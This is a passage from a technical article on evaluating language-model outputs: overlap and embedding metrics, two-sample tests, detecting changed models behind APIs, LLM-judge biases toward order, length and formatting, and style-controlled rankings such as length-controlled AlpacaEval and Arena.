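- Helpfulness is the share of required keywords that it contains, such as "temperature" and "resistance" for a question about superconductivity.

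The fluency score starts to fall when an answer exceeds 100 characters, is halved at 125 and reaches zero at 150. The other two parts penalize long answers less, because the program may truncate an answer before scoring it. "Truthfulness" is too strong a name, since a false sentence made of common phrases would pass.

Across 50 models, the benchmark's scores correlated at 0.9896 with GPT-4o's ratings of answers to the same questions. That is very high for a benchmark based on character counts and keywords, but the conditions were favourable. The prompt showed each model 20 sample answers in the required style, so answers differed little in length or format. GPT-4o also saw the sample answer when rating, so both scores rewarded closeness to much the same text. And a high correlation across 50 very different models doesn't show that the benchmark can separate two versions of one assistant.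 Across 37 models, its correlations with two established Japanese benchmarks were lower, though still above 0.7.

Another limitation is that models wrote the references, so a correct fact that the three models rarely mentioned counts as an error in the truthfulness score. Building the reference set from only one of the models barely changed the results (correlation above 0.999), but all three could still share the same mistakes. The references did not cap the scores, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.930) and GPT-4o (0.862) both scored higher than the reference set itself (0.849).

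German legal solutions are much longer, but they follow a fixed structure and cite the same statutes. On the 45 human-graded solutions in *BenGER*, BLEU had a correlation of 0.70 with the average human grade, close to the LLM judge's 0.76, while sentence embeddings had a correlation of only 0.32. Controlling for length weakened the link between overlap and grades but did not remove it.

Embeddings probably did badly because every solution discusses the same case as its reference, so even a poor one is on topic. On the benchmark's larger set of 581 published exam cases, Llama 4's solutions had an average similarity of 0.749 to the references and Claude Sonnet 4.6's had 0.747, although the LLM judge gave them 36.1 and 51.5 points out of 100. BERTScore did far better on this set, where ranking the benchmark's 12 systems by average BERTScore gave a correlation of 0.97 with the judge's ranking.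 However, no human graded those solutions, and averaging over hundreds of cases hides errors on single ones.

Overlap metrics fail when good answers can differ completely. Nam and colleagues showed education experts three comments on the same student's work and asked which one differed most in content. They measured how far each metric's choices were from the experts', with 0 for perfect agreement. For comments on mathematical reasoning, uniform guessing and BLEU both scored 0.650, while GPT-4.1 as a judge scored 0.541. Two embedding models, GPT-2 XL and ada, scored 0.653 and 0.650.

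The embeddings' result may be partly an artefact of the formula that turned similarities into choices, which gives nearly equal probabilities whenever all three similarities are high. With similarities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.80, for example, the odd comment gets a probability of only 0.36. But the formula can't explain why, on the same data, the embedding similarities also had no significant correlation with similarity scores that GPT-4.1 gave directly.

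A newer approach trains a small model to predict quality ratings. In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 rate about 539,000 texts in 107 languages for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. They trained models with fewer than a billion parameters on these ratings, then tested them on 8,617 texts in six languages that people had rated from 1 to 5. The best model was off by 0.78 points on average, compared with 0.92 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.01 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite when those were prompted to act as judges.

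This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average human rating was 4.33 and ratings of 1 or 2 were rare except for paraphrases. A program that always answered "4" would be within one point of nearly every human rating, while the best of the trained scorers were that close for only 74% of texts. The scorers give repeatable results, but they learned from an LLM judge and, as Alam and colleagues acknowledge, probably inherited its preferences. They can't serve as an independent check on GPT-4.1, and perhaps not on similar judges either.

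The evidence on older metrics is inconsistent even within one task. Oliva and colleagues cite Rankel and colleagues (2013), who found ROUGE-1 the weakest ROUGE variant on news summaries, and Peyrard and colleagues (2017), who found it the strongest on another dataset. They also cite Novikova and colleagues (2017), who found that overlap metrics could identify bad systems but did not reliably distinguish medium-quality output from good. Two successive versions of an assistant are usually both decent, so a small change in BLEU or BERTScore is very weak evidence of which is better, though a large drop is still worth investigating.

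### Comparing two whole samples

MAUVE, a metric from 2021, compares two whole collections of texts, so like the compression ratio it can reveal a loss of variety that no single answer shows. It embeds the texts, sorts the vectors into clusters, and calculates what share of each collection falls into each cluster. It then measures how far each collection's shares are from various mixtures of the two sets of shares, and turns the results into a score between 0 and 1, where higher means more alike. Nam and colleagues point out that MAUVE inherits the embedding model's sensitivity to length and style. It also needs large samples. With 200 answers from each version and 50 clusters, the average cluster holds only four answers from each version, so the shares are very noisy.

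Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does without clusters. It uses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two texts, and compares similarity within the samples to similarity between them:

MMD = (average similarity within old) + (average similarity within new) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new)

Some papers use the name MMD for the square root. If both samples come from the same distribution, the expected value is 0. A permutation test shows whether the observed value is too large to be chance. It pools the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random and recalculates MMD. If the version makes no difference, the MMD from the real split should be similar to those from the random splits.

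Suppose the team sends one prompt to each version five times. Four of the new answers open with a heading, and none of the old ones do. Let the kernel be 1 if two answers are alike in this respect and 0 if they aren't. The old answers are all alike, so their average similarity is 1. Among the ten pairs of new answers, six are alike, which gives 0.6. Of the 25 pairs with one old and one new answer, five are alike, which gives 0.2. MMD is therefore 1 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.2.

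There are 252 ways to split ten answers into a first and a second group of five:

| Answers with a heading in the first group | Number of splits | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 60 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 120 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.20 |

Twelve of the 252 splits have an MMD of at least 1.2, so the p-value is about 0.048. With only three answers from each version, there would be 20 splits, and the p-value could not fall below 0.1, however different the versions were.

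If the team has 200 prompts and one answer to each from each version, it should shuffle by randomly swapping the two answers to the same prompt, so that each group still has one answer to every prompt. There are too many possible shuffles to list, but 999 random ones are enough for most purposes. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the MMD of the original groups) / 1,000.

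The kernel determines what the test can detect. The one in the example detects only headings. *AgentProv* (2026) uses a similar kernel to compare which tools an AI agent chooses. Because the list of tools is finite, the true MMD is 0 only if the two agents choose each tool at the same rate in each situation. A kernel that checks whether two free-text answers are identical has the same property in theory, but long answers are almost never identical, so it detects little in a small sample. An embedding kernel needs fewer answers but misses differences that the embeddings don't capture.

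To show that two versions behave the same, the team needs an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the versions differ by at least some margin and looks for evidence against it. A large p-value from a test for a difference isn't enough, because the sample may be too small to detect one. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops equivalence tests for MMD. Choosing the margin is the hard part in practice, since few people know what an MMD of 0.02 means for users.

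### Detecting a changed model behind an API

Many teams use a model that another company runs and offers through an API. The company can change the model without changing its name, so an evaluation from last month may not describe the current version.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used a two-sample test to check whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. They asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers per passage. Their kernel compares only answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token or character, so the test needs at least two answers per prompt from each source. In simulations, it detected changes such as watermarking and quantization (storing a model's weights less precisely to save money) with a median power of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, they found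 that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had published.

A detectable change does not always affect quality. On a set of coding problems, MMD explained only 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two sources. Some pairs had a large MMD but similar accuracy because both sources failed nearly every problem, but in different ways.

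Later methods are cheaper or more sensitive, though several need more access. The Rank-based Uniformity Test, which *DiFR* (2025) summarises, needs a local copy of the reference model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that some APIs report for a single output token. Its hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models, where users might expect the most stability.

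In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes using only the output text. They look for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it alternates between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model outputs only one of them. Each check sends five such prompts three times each.

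They tested the method on deliberately altered open models. An altered model got a higher change score than an unaltered one 90% of the time (50% would be chance), at a cost of about $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. The best version of Gao and colleagues' test reached 88% and cost $67. In 23 days of monitoring 53 commercial endpoints, the new method found lasting changes on eight. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, a switch from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. The method doesn't work everywhere, since about a quarter of the endpoints in a separate survey had no suitable prompts that were cheap to use.

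*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether companies that resell access to other companies' models serve the model they claim to. The test has the reseller's model pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, and compares how often it picks each item with how often a trusted copy does. An audit took 250 requests to the reseller and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models priced. The test detected most substitutions among 16 models, but changed settings, a hidden system prompt or an added search tool can also raise an alarm when the model hasn't been substituted.

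These tests show that an endpoint's behaviour has changed, but not why, and the most sensitive ones react to changes that no user would notice. Chauvin and colleagues' method scored 87% on models that had received a single step of extra training. A positive result makes it more plausible that a score moved because the judged model changed, but it doesn't show whether the answers got better. All of the tests need earlier outputs or a trusted copy of the old model for comparison. Anyone who evaluates a hosted model should therefore send a few of the test prompts with every run and save the replies, because it is usually too late to collect them once the provider has replaced the model.

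## How much judges respond to length, formatting and order

If the team's judge prefers long or heavily formatted answers, the average could rise from 7.4 to 7.8 without any improvement in content. Evaluators test for such a preference by changing one property of an answer, keeping the rest the same, and checking whether the verdict moves. In pairwise comparison, they show the same two answers in both orders, pair an answer with a padded version of itself, or pair a Markdown version with plain prose. A bias score summarises the result for padding or formatting:

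b = share of verdicts for the version with the property − share of verdicts for the version without it

If there are no ties, a judge that picks the padded version 70% of the time has a score of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A score near 0 means no overall preference.

### Answer order

Swapping the order is the cleanest of these tests, because it can't change which answer is better. A judge that has to name a winner may pick the same answer in both orders. If it picks the same slot in both orders instead, its verdict depended on position. Let f₁ be the share of pairs on which it picks the first slot twice, and f₂ the share on which it picks the second slot twice. Then:

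flip rate = f₁ + f₂

share of verdicts for the first slot = 0.5 + (f₁ − f₂) / 2

A judge can divide its verdicts evenly between the first and second slots and still flip often when the order is swapped. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 Guardian science articles, after forcing all summaries of an article to nearly the same length. With the article at the top of the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first slot in both orders on 52.25% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 1%, a flip rate of 53%. The first slot received 75.6% of its verdicts. With the article at the bottom, GPT-OSS-120b picked the first slot in both orders on 11.3% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 12.3%. The first slot received 49.5% of its verdicts, but it still flipped on 24%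 of pairs. Randomising the order would stop either judge from favouring one system on average, but the flipped verdicts would still carry almost no information about quality.

The slot a judge favours can change with the prompt. Zarei and colleagues found that judges favoured the slot next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout they tried, so DeepSeek-V3.1 switched to favouring the second slot when the article came last. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite for the same model on SummEval, where it picked the second slot in both orders on 273 pairs and the first slot in both orders on 27. A team therefore can't look up a correction for its judge, and has to test again after changing the prompt template.

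The size of the effect also depends on the answers. The audit by Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments. For 17 of its 21 judges, it reports flip rates on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder pairs in which one answer is objectively correct:

| Judge | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
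| GPT-OSS-120b | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Average of 17 judges | 9.9% | 17.3% |

These flip rates are mostly lower than the 25% to 50% that Norman and colleagues cite from earlier work. GPT-OSS-120b flipped on 5.2% of MT-Bench pairs but on about 24% of the Guardian summaries, where the candidates were close to paraphrases of each other and the judge had to name a winner. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 12.3% of MT-Bench pairs. On SummEval, *BayesJudge* classed 908 pairs as biased by order, and the judge picked the second slot both times on 794 of them. Very small judges can do worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama3-8B. Two successive versions of an assistant often give similar answers, so the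 team's flip rates will probably be closer to those on the Guardian summaries than those on MT-Bench.

Embeddings don't help much in finding unreliable verdicts. The average cosine similarity between summaries was 0.876 in pairs where the judge's verdict flipped and 0.868 in pairs where it was consistent.

A simpler test is to give the judge two copies of the same answer. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with five judges and found position bias scores of at most 0.04, which mostly shows that the judges can recognise identical texts and call a tie. Order still mattered when the answers differed. Soumik also ran 400 real MT-Bench pairs in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. This raised the share of ties from 4% to 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o.

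Letting the judge declare a tie often fails to reduce disagreement between the two orders. In the experiment on summaries, it increased disagreement in six of eight settings. GPT-5-mini's verdicts differed between orders on 27.1% of pairs without the option and 39.2% with it, because it often called a tie in only one of the orders. When judges first wrote an analysis of each summary on four criteria and could also call a tie, disagreement fell by 44% to 65% compared with judging each criterion without either measure. But they then named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of comparisons and called a tie both times on most of the rest, so a judge used this way will miss many small improvements.

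### Repeatable judges and agreement with people

Norman and colleagues measure position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts favouring the answer in the first slot. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125) both had a strong position bias, but they also had the highest test-retest reliabilities in the audit, 0.992 and 0.988.

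The exact values are doubtful, though. By the formulas above, this distance can't exceed half the flip rate if every verdict names a winner, but it does for nine of the 17 judges with both figures. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate of 0.189, for example, would allow a distance of at most 0.095. The two figures come from separate runs, which is unlikely to explain a factor of two, but ties might. If a tie counts as the first slot not winning, a judge with no position preference that ties on 20% of its verdicts gets a distance of 0.1. Alternatively, the program may have translated swapped verdicts back to the original labels, in which case the number measures which answers the judge prefers rather than which slot. The paper doesn't specify the coding, so the flip rates are safer to use. Qwen 3 8B also has the highest flip rate on MT-Bench, so the contrast with its repeatability holds either way.

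Agreement with people doesn't expose the problem. Qwen 3 8B matched 81.0% of human labels on MT-Bench, compared with 85.1% for the best judge. Norman and colleagues report that correcting for chance lowers agreement on this benchmark by 34 to 41 percentage points, from 79–85% to a kappa of 0.38–0.51. Chance can explain only part of that drop. They put chance agreement at about a third, which would turn 85% agreement into a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because the percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie and kappa apparently includes them. Soumik counted ties in both figures, and the best configuration had 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.55, a gap of 16 points.

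### Length

Judges often pick the longer answer. Before Zarei and colleagues equalised the lengths, the judge picked the longer summary in 74% of the comparisons where it named a winner, and the correlation between length difference and verdict was about 0.25. In *MeditronFO* (2026), which compares medical models, the correlation between preference and the logarithm of the length ratio was 0.13 for one judge and 0.14 for another.

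These figures don't establish verbosity bias, because a longer answer may be better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributed much of the advantage of long answers to the extra information they contain. In the original *JudgmentBench* (2026) data, the answer designed to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the human comparisons, so choosing by length would have given almost the same results as choosing by quality. When Zarei and colleagues rewrote the summaries to about a tenth of the article's length, the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%, but the rewriting may have removed content as well as padding.

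Soumik used a more controlled test. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions and then expanded the answers without adding facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the long ones 178. As a control, there were also 25 thorough answers that a program had cut to about 40% of their length, where the longer version really was more complete. All five judges usually preferred the complete version, in 88% to 100% of cases. They differed much more on the padded answers. Norman and colleagues tested the same five models, measuring verbosity bias as the correlation between length difference and verdict on MT-Bench:

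| Judge | Bias score on padded pairs | Length correlation, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The correlation stayed below 0.011 for all 21 judges in the audit, and Norman and colleagues concluded that verbosity bias had become small under their prompt. The choice of judge can't explain the conflict, because the five models are the same.

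The correlation between length and judge preference on ordinary pairs combines the effect of length with the effect of everything that varies with length. An unbiased judge would show a positive correlation if the longer answers were better, and a judge biased toward length could show a correlation near zero if they were worse. The padding test is meant to hold quality constant, so it is better evidence about bias.

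A programming mistake could also have produced the near-zero correlations. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, and answer A is 100 words longer than answer B. With A first, the length difference (first slot minus second) is +100 and the verdict is "first", coded as +1. After the swap, the difference is −100 and the verdict is "second", coded as −1. The difference and the verdict have the same sign in both orders, so the correlation is positive. But if the program doesn't recompute the difference after the swap, it pairs +100 with +1 and then with −1. The two cancel, and the correlation is zero even though length decided every verdict.

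Norman and colleagues don't say how they handled this, and their correlations look a little too small. If length and verdict were unrelated, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02 in either direction with 2,391 pairs, but the average over the 21 judges was 0.003. This is weak evidence of a mistake, because the judges rated the same pairs and often agreed, so their results are not independent. Still, the audit is a poor reason to stop testing for verbosity bias.

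Soumik's figures come from only 50 pairs, so the standard error of a bias score is up to 1/√50, or 0.14. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly prefer longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4's apparent preference for shorter ones could easily be chance. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposedly expanded answer was the shorter one. The figures above come from a corrected analysis that uses the actual lengths, whereas an earlier one scored the verdicts by slot. One of the paper's summary claims is still that all five judges prefer concise answers, which the corrected figures contradict.

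The team's judge scores one answer at a time, and padding seems to matter less there. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model added a few explanatory or transitional phrases to answers, and human raters confirmed that the edits preserved quality. On a scale from 1 to 10, the scores given by Llama-3.1-8B rose by 0.04 to 0.32 points depending on the benchmark, with an average of about 0.16. Adding a sentence that claimed the answer had been carefully revised raised them by about 0.78. The edits affected stronger judges less. The average effect of five kinds of favourable edit, including these two, was 0.24 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.02 for GPT-4.1. The added phrases were short, so an update that doubles the length of every answer might have a larger effect.

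### Formatting

To test formatting, Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 50 answers in both Markdown and plain prose, and showed the judges each pair in both orders. The bias scores in favour of Markdown were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. For four of the five judges, this bias was about as large as the preference for padding or, more often, larger. A model wrote both versions, so their wording may also have differed slightly.

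A preference for Markdown could be reasonable if readers share it. On a subsample of 30 pairs, two people, one of them Soumik, chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, while the judges' rates ranged from 53% (GPT-4o) to 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so neither version was clearly easier to read. The study is very small, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% is far outside the 13-point margin of error that Soumik gives for the human figure.

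The preference for Markdown also varied with the topic. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown every time. On creative writing, their scores were 0.25 and 0.00, and GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). Each score is based on only 20 verdicts. Headings and lists may well make a technical solution easier to follow, so some of the preference could reflect usefulness.

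Whether a judge overvalues formatting depends on what its users want, and larger collections of human votes show that people often favour formatted answers too. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes on a French government website where users compare two anonymous models. A difference of one standard deviation in the use of bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning after adjustment for the models' identities and other formatting, and 11% after further adjustment for length and language. Users may have been rewarding clearer organisation rather than the bold type itself. In *DSArena* (2026), which used 500 comparisons of data analyses, people put more weight on visual presentation than LLM judges did, the reverse of Soumik's result.

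Changes to whitespace are easier to interpret because they should rarely matter. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, added blank lines, extra spaces or indentation to student essays that judges graded from 1 to 6. On average, four judges gave the expected grade 35% to 53% of the time on the edited essays and only 38% of the time on unedited copies. The judges were unreliable on this task even without the edits, and about ten essays per test are too few to tell whether whitespace made the grading worse. On a set of yes-or-no safety judgments, the judges were right on 83% of unedited copies, 73% to 83% of answers with altered whitespace and 65% of longer rewrites.

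Prompting can reduce one bias and increase another. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step, Claude Sonnet 4's preference for Markdown fell from 0.68 to 0.49, but GPT-4o's length bias score rose from −0.04 to +0.26. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited built-in reasoning where they could, so their results may not apply to a judge that reasons before it answers.

### A protocol for probing a judge

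Published figures on the effects of length, formatting and order are a poor guide to any particular judge, because they vary with the prompt and the answers and mostly describe older models. A team can test its own judge in an afternoon, using its real judge prompt, settings and kind of answers.

1. **Measure the noise.** Have the judge score 100 unedited answers twice. An edit matters only if it changes the scores by more than repetition does.

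2. **Swap the order.** For a pairwise judge, run 100 pairs in both orders, including pairs of similar quality. Report f₁, f₂ and the share of pairs with a tie in only one order. A judge that scores single answers has no answer order to swap, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of score options and criteria in a rubric also affects judges, so reverse those instead.

3. **Pad the answers.** Ask a model for a longer version with the same claims, then count the words to confirm that it is longer and have a person check a sample for new content. The prompt needs care. One that *One Bias After Another* (2026) used for testing reward models asks for more explanation and "additional context", which could make an answer better. Include some truncated answers as a control, because a judge that ignores missing content isn't fair, just insensitive.

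4. **Remove the formatting.** Delete the Markdown symbols with a program, so that every word stays the same, and compare the result with the original. Turning lists into flowing prose is a separate test, because it changes the wording.

5. **Ask some users.** Show a sample of the formatted and plain versions, in random order, to a few people who didn't design the test. If they prefer Markdown 60% of the time and the judge does so 95% of the time, the difference is the part to worry about.

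6. **Calculate the uncertainty.** Treat each pair as one observation, even if the judge saw it in both orders. The standard error of a bias score is at most 1/√n, so 100 pairs can reveal a strong bias but not a score of 0.1. For single-answer grading, use the average change in score. If the changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 answers give a standard error of 0.1.

Suppose a team's new model version scores 0.4 points higher than the old one, and padding answers is known to raise the team's scores by 0.3 points. Padding could explain most of the rise if the new version pads its answers to a similar degree, but very little if its answers are only a few words longer. Estimating how much it explains requires a statistical correction for length.

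## Separating answer quality from length and formatting

The usual correction is to fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from which model wrote each answer and the differences in length or formatting between answers. The evaluator then sets those differences to zero in the fitted equation to calculate the model's adjusted score. If the judge grades answers from 1 to 10, a linear regression of each prompt's change in score on its change in length is enough, and the intercept estimates the change in score at equal length. For pairwise verdicts, evaluators use logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a win, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of winning.

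### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each of a model's answers with a baseline answer, also by GPT-4 Turbo, and returns the probability that the model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that a model could raise its win rate a lot just by writing more, and proposed this regression:

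log-odds of a win = θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ

Here θ is the model's overall quality relative to the baseline, d is the length difference on the instruction, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect for this model. The tanh function levels off, so an extra 100 words matter less when the answer is already much longer than the baseline's. The last term accounts for how hard the instruction is for the baseline (γ) and how much the model's results depend on that difficulty (ψ). Setting d to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

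Suppose an answer to one instruction is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, φ is 0.5, and the equation predicts a 60% chance of a win. The log-odds are ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, and length contributes 0.5 × tanh(1) = 0.38 of that. Without the length term, the chance of a win is about 51%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible:

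| Model | Prompted style | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Standard | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Detailed | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Concise | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | Standard | 15.7% | 25.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | Detailed | 24.4% | 30.3% |

Across the models tested, the relative spread between the three styles fell from 25% to 10%. The remaining gaps may reflect real differences in quality, because a concise answer may leave out something useful.

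The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena did not adjust for length at the time, so its ranking reflected the voters' preference for long answers. Even so, the correction improved the match, which suggests that the judge overvalued length more than the voters did.

The method can go badly wrong when it has to extrapolate. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. A penalty on large values of φ lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises the same problem for ordinary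 models. The regression needs some long and some short answers from every model, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for both. If a team's new version writes 80 to 120 words more than the old one on every prompt, the data contain no comparison at equal length, and the adjusted score is an extrapolation.

### Chatbot Arena's style control

The correction works the same way for people's votes as for a judge's verdicts. On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four features to the site's ranking model: length in tokens and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases.

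log-odds that A wins = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each model has one strength β, and each feature has one coefficient γ that applies to all models. The difference z in a feature is (A − B) / (A + B), where A and B are the feature's values for the two answers, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Before rescaling, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

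With length and formatting controlled for, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most frontier models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard prompts. Length had the largest effect. Its published coefficient was 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation longer had about 28% higher odds of winning (e^0.249 = 1.28). One standard deviation more headings, lists or bold text raised the odds by only 2% to 3%.

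These coefficients don't carry over to other data. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same four features to votes on chat models that ten AI agents had trained from one base model. In the first round, list items had the largest coefficient (0.294), and the interval for length included zero. In the second round, length had the largest coefficient (0.394), and the one for bold text fell from 0.223 to about zero. Each fit used only about 800 to 1,100 votes, and features that usually occur together are hard to separate. Zilinskas and colleagues found, even with far more votes, that the association of headings with winning fell from 22% to 9% once the regression included the other formatting features.

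Even so, style control can change the conclusion. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA's own chat version of the base model led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 points to 1,161. With style control, the two were almost level at 1,095 and 1,094. Between rounds, each agent received the votes on its model and trained it further. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most. Its style-controlled gap to NVIDIA's model narrowed from 207 points to 35, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Many questions need more than 61 tokens, so the longer answers were probably more useful. But style control may also have removed too little of the effect of length, and the ratings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

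Both methods are common. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on training models from preferences, uses length-controlled AlpacaEval, and *SciArena* (2025) controls for length and formatting in its ranking of models on scientific questions. *Copilot Arena* (2025), which ranks coding assistants, controlled for completion length and response time and found that models changed rank only within tiers. Huang and colleagues report that the style-controlled ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025, and LMArena has published the code.

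Arena doesn't apply the control everywhere. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena returned the search leaderboard to unadjusted scores by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026, Arena added two more terms for votes from battles that it had inserted into ordinary chats. One adjusts for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other adjusts for an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns.

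Adjusting a ranking for length and formatting doesn't necessarily make it a better measure of ability. When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for formatting, length and language in the French votes, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, and GPT-OSS-120b fell 48 places. Comparisons with external benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking tracked capability better than the raw one. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings.

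### Why comparisons can't separate quality from bias

A judge may pick long answers because it overvalues length or because the long answers are better. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that pairwise verdicts alone can't distinguish these explanations when every answer has its own quality term. They start from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds that answer a beats answer b equal the difference in their qualities, and add two sources of bias:

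log-odds that a wins = θ(a) − θ(b) + c × (x(a) − x(b)) + κ

Here θ is an answer's quality, and x encodes a surface feature, such as length, with 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a terse one. The coefficient c is the judge's bias toward that feature, and κ is its bias toward the answer shown first.

Now pick any number δ, replace every θ by θ + δx, and replace c by c − δ. The part of the equation that contains θ and c becomes:

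θ(a) + δx(a) − θ(b) − δx(b) + (c − δ) × (x(a) − x(b))

The quality terms add δ × (x(a) − x(b)) and the bias term subtracts the same amount, so the predictions don't change. The verdicts therefore determine only the sum θ + cx (which Xu and colleagues call apparent quality), up to a constant shared by all answers. They can also determine κ, because the same pair can appear in both orders.

Suppose a long answer (x = 1) has an apparent quality of 1.0 and a short one (x = 0) has 0.4. Two explanations fit equally well:

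| | No bias (c = 0) | Bias toward length (c = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the long answer | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Quality of the short answer | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Log-odds that the long answer wins | 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 0.6 |
| Probability that it wins | 65% | 65% |
| Better answer | long | short |

More comparisons don't help determine c. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts, the largest with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. In every set, they could move c up or down by 1 and refit the qualities without making the fit worse.

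Software still returns a value for c because it adds a prior, an assumption that θ and c are probably close to zero. If the prior on c is weak and x is a yes-or-no feature, the estimate is roughly the difference in average apparent quality between answers with the feature and answers without it. For example, if long answers look 0.8 better on average, the software subtracts about 0.8 from the apparent quality of each. This is right only if long answers are actually no better on average. A simpler method, which regresses apparent quality on length and keeps the remainder, relies on the same assumption and worked equally well in the paper's main experiment.

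### One quality term per system

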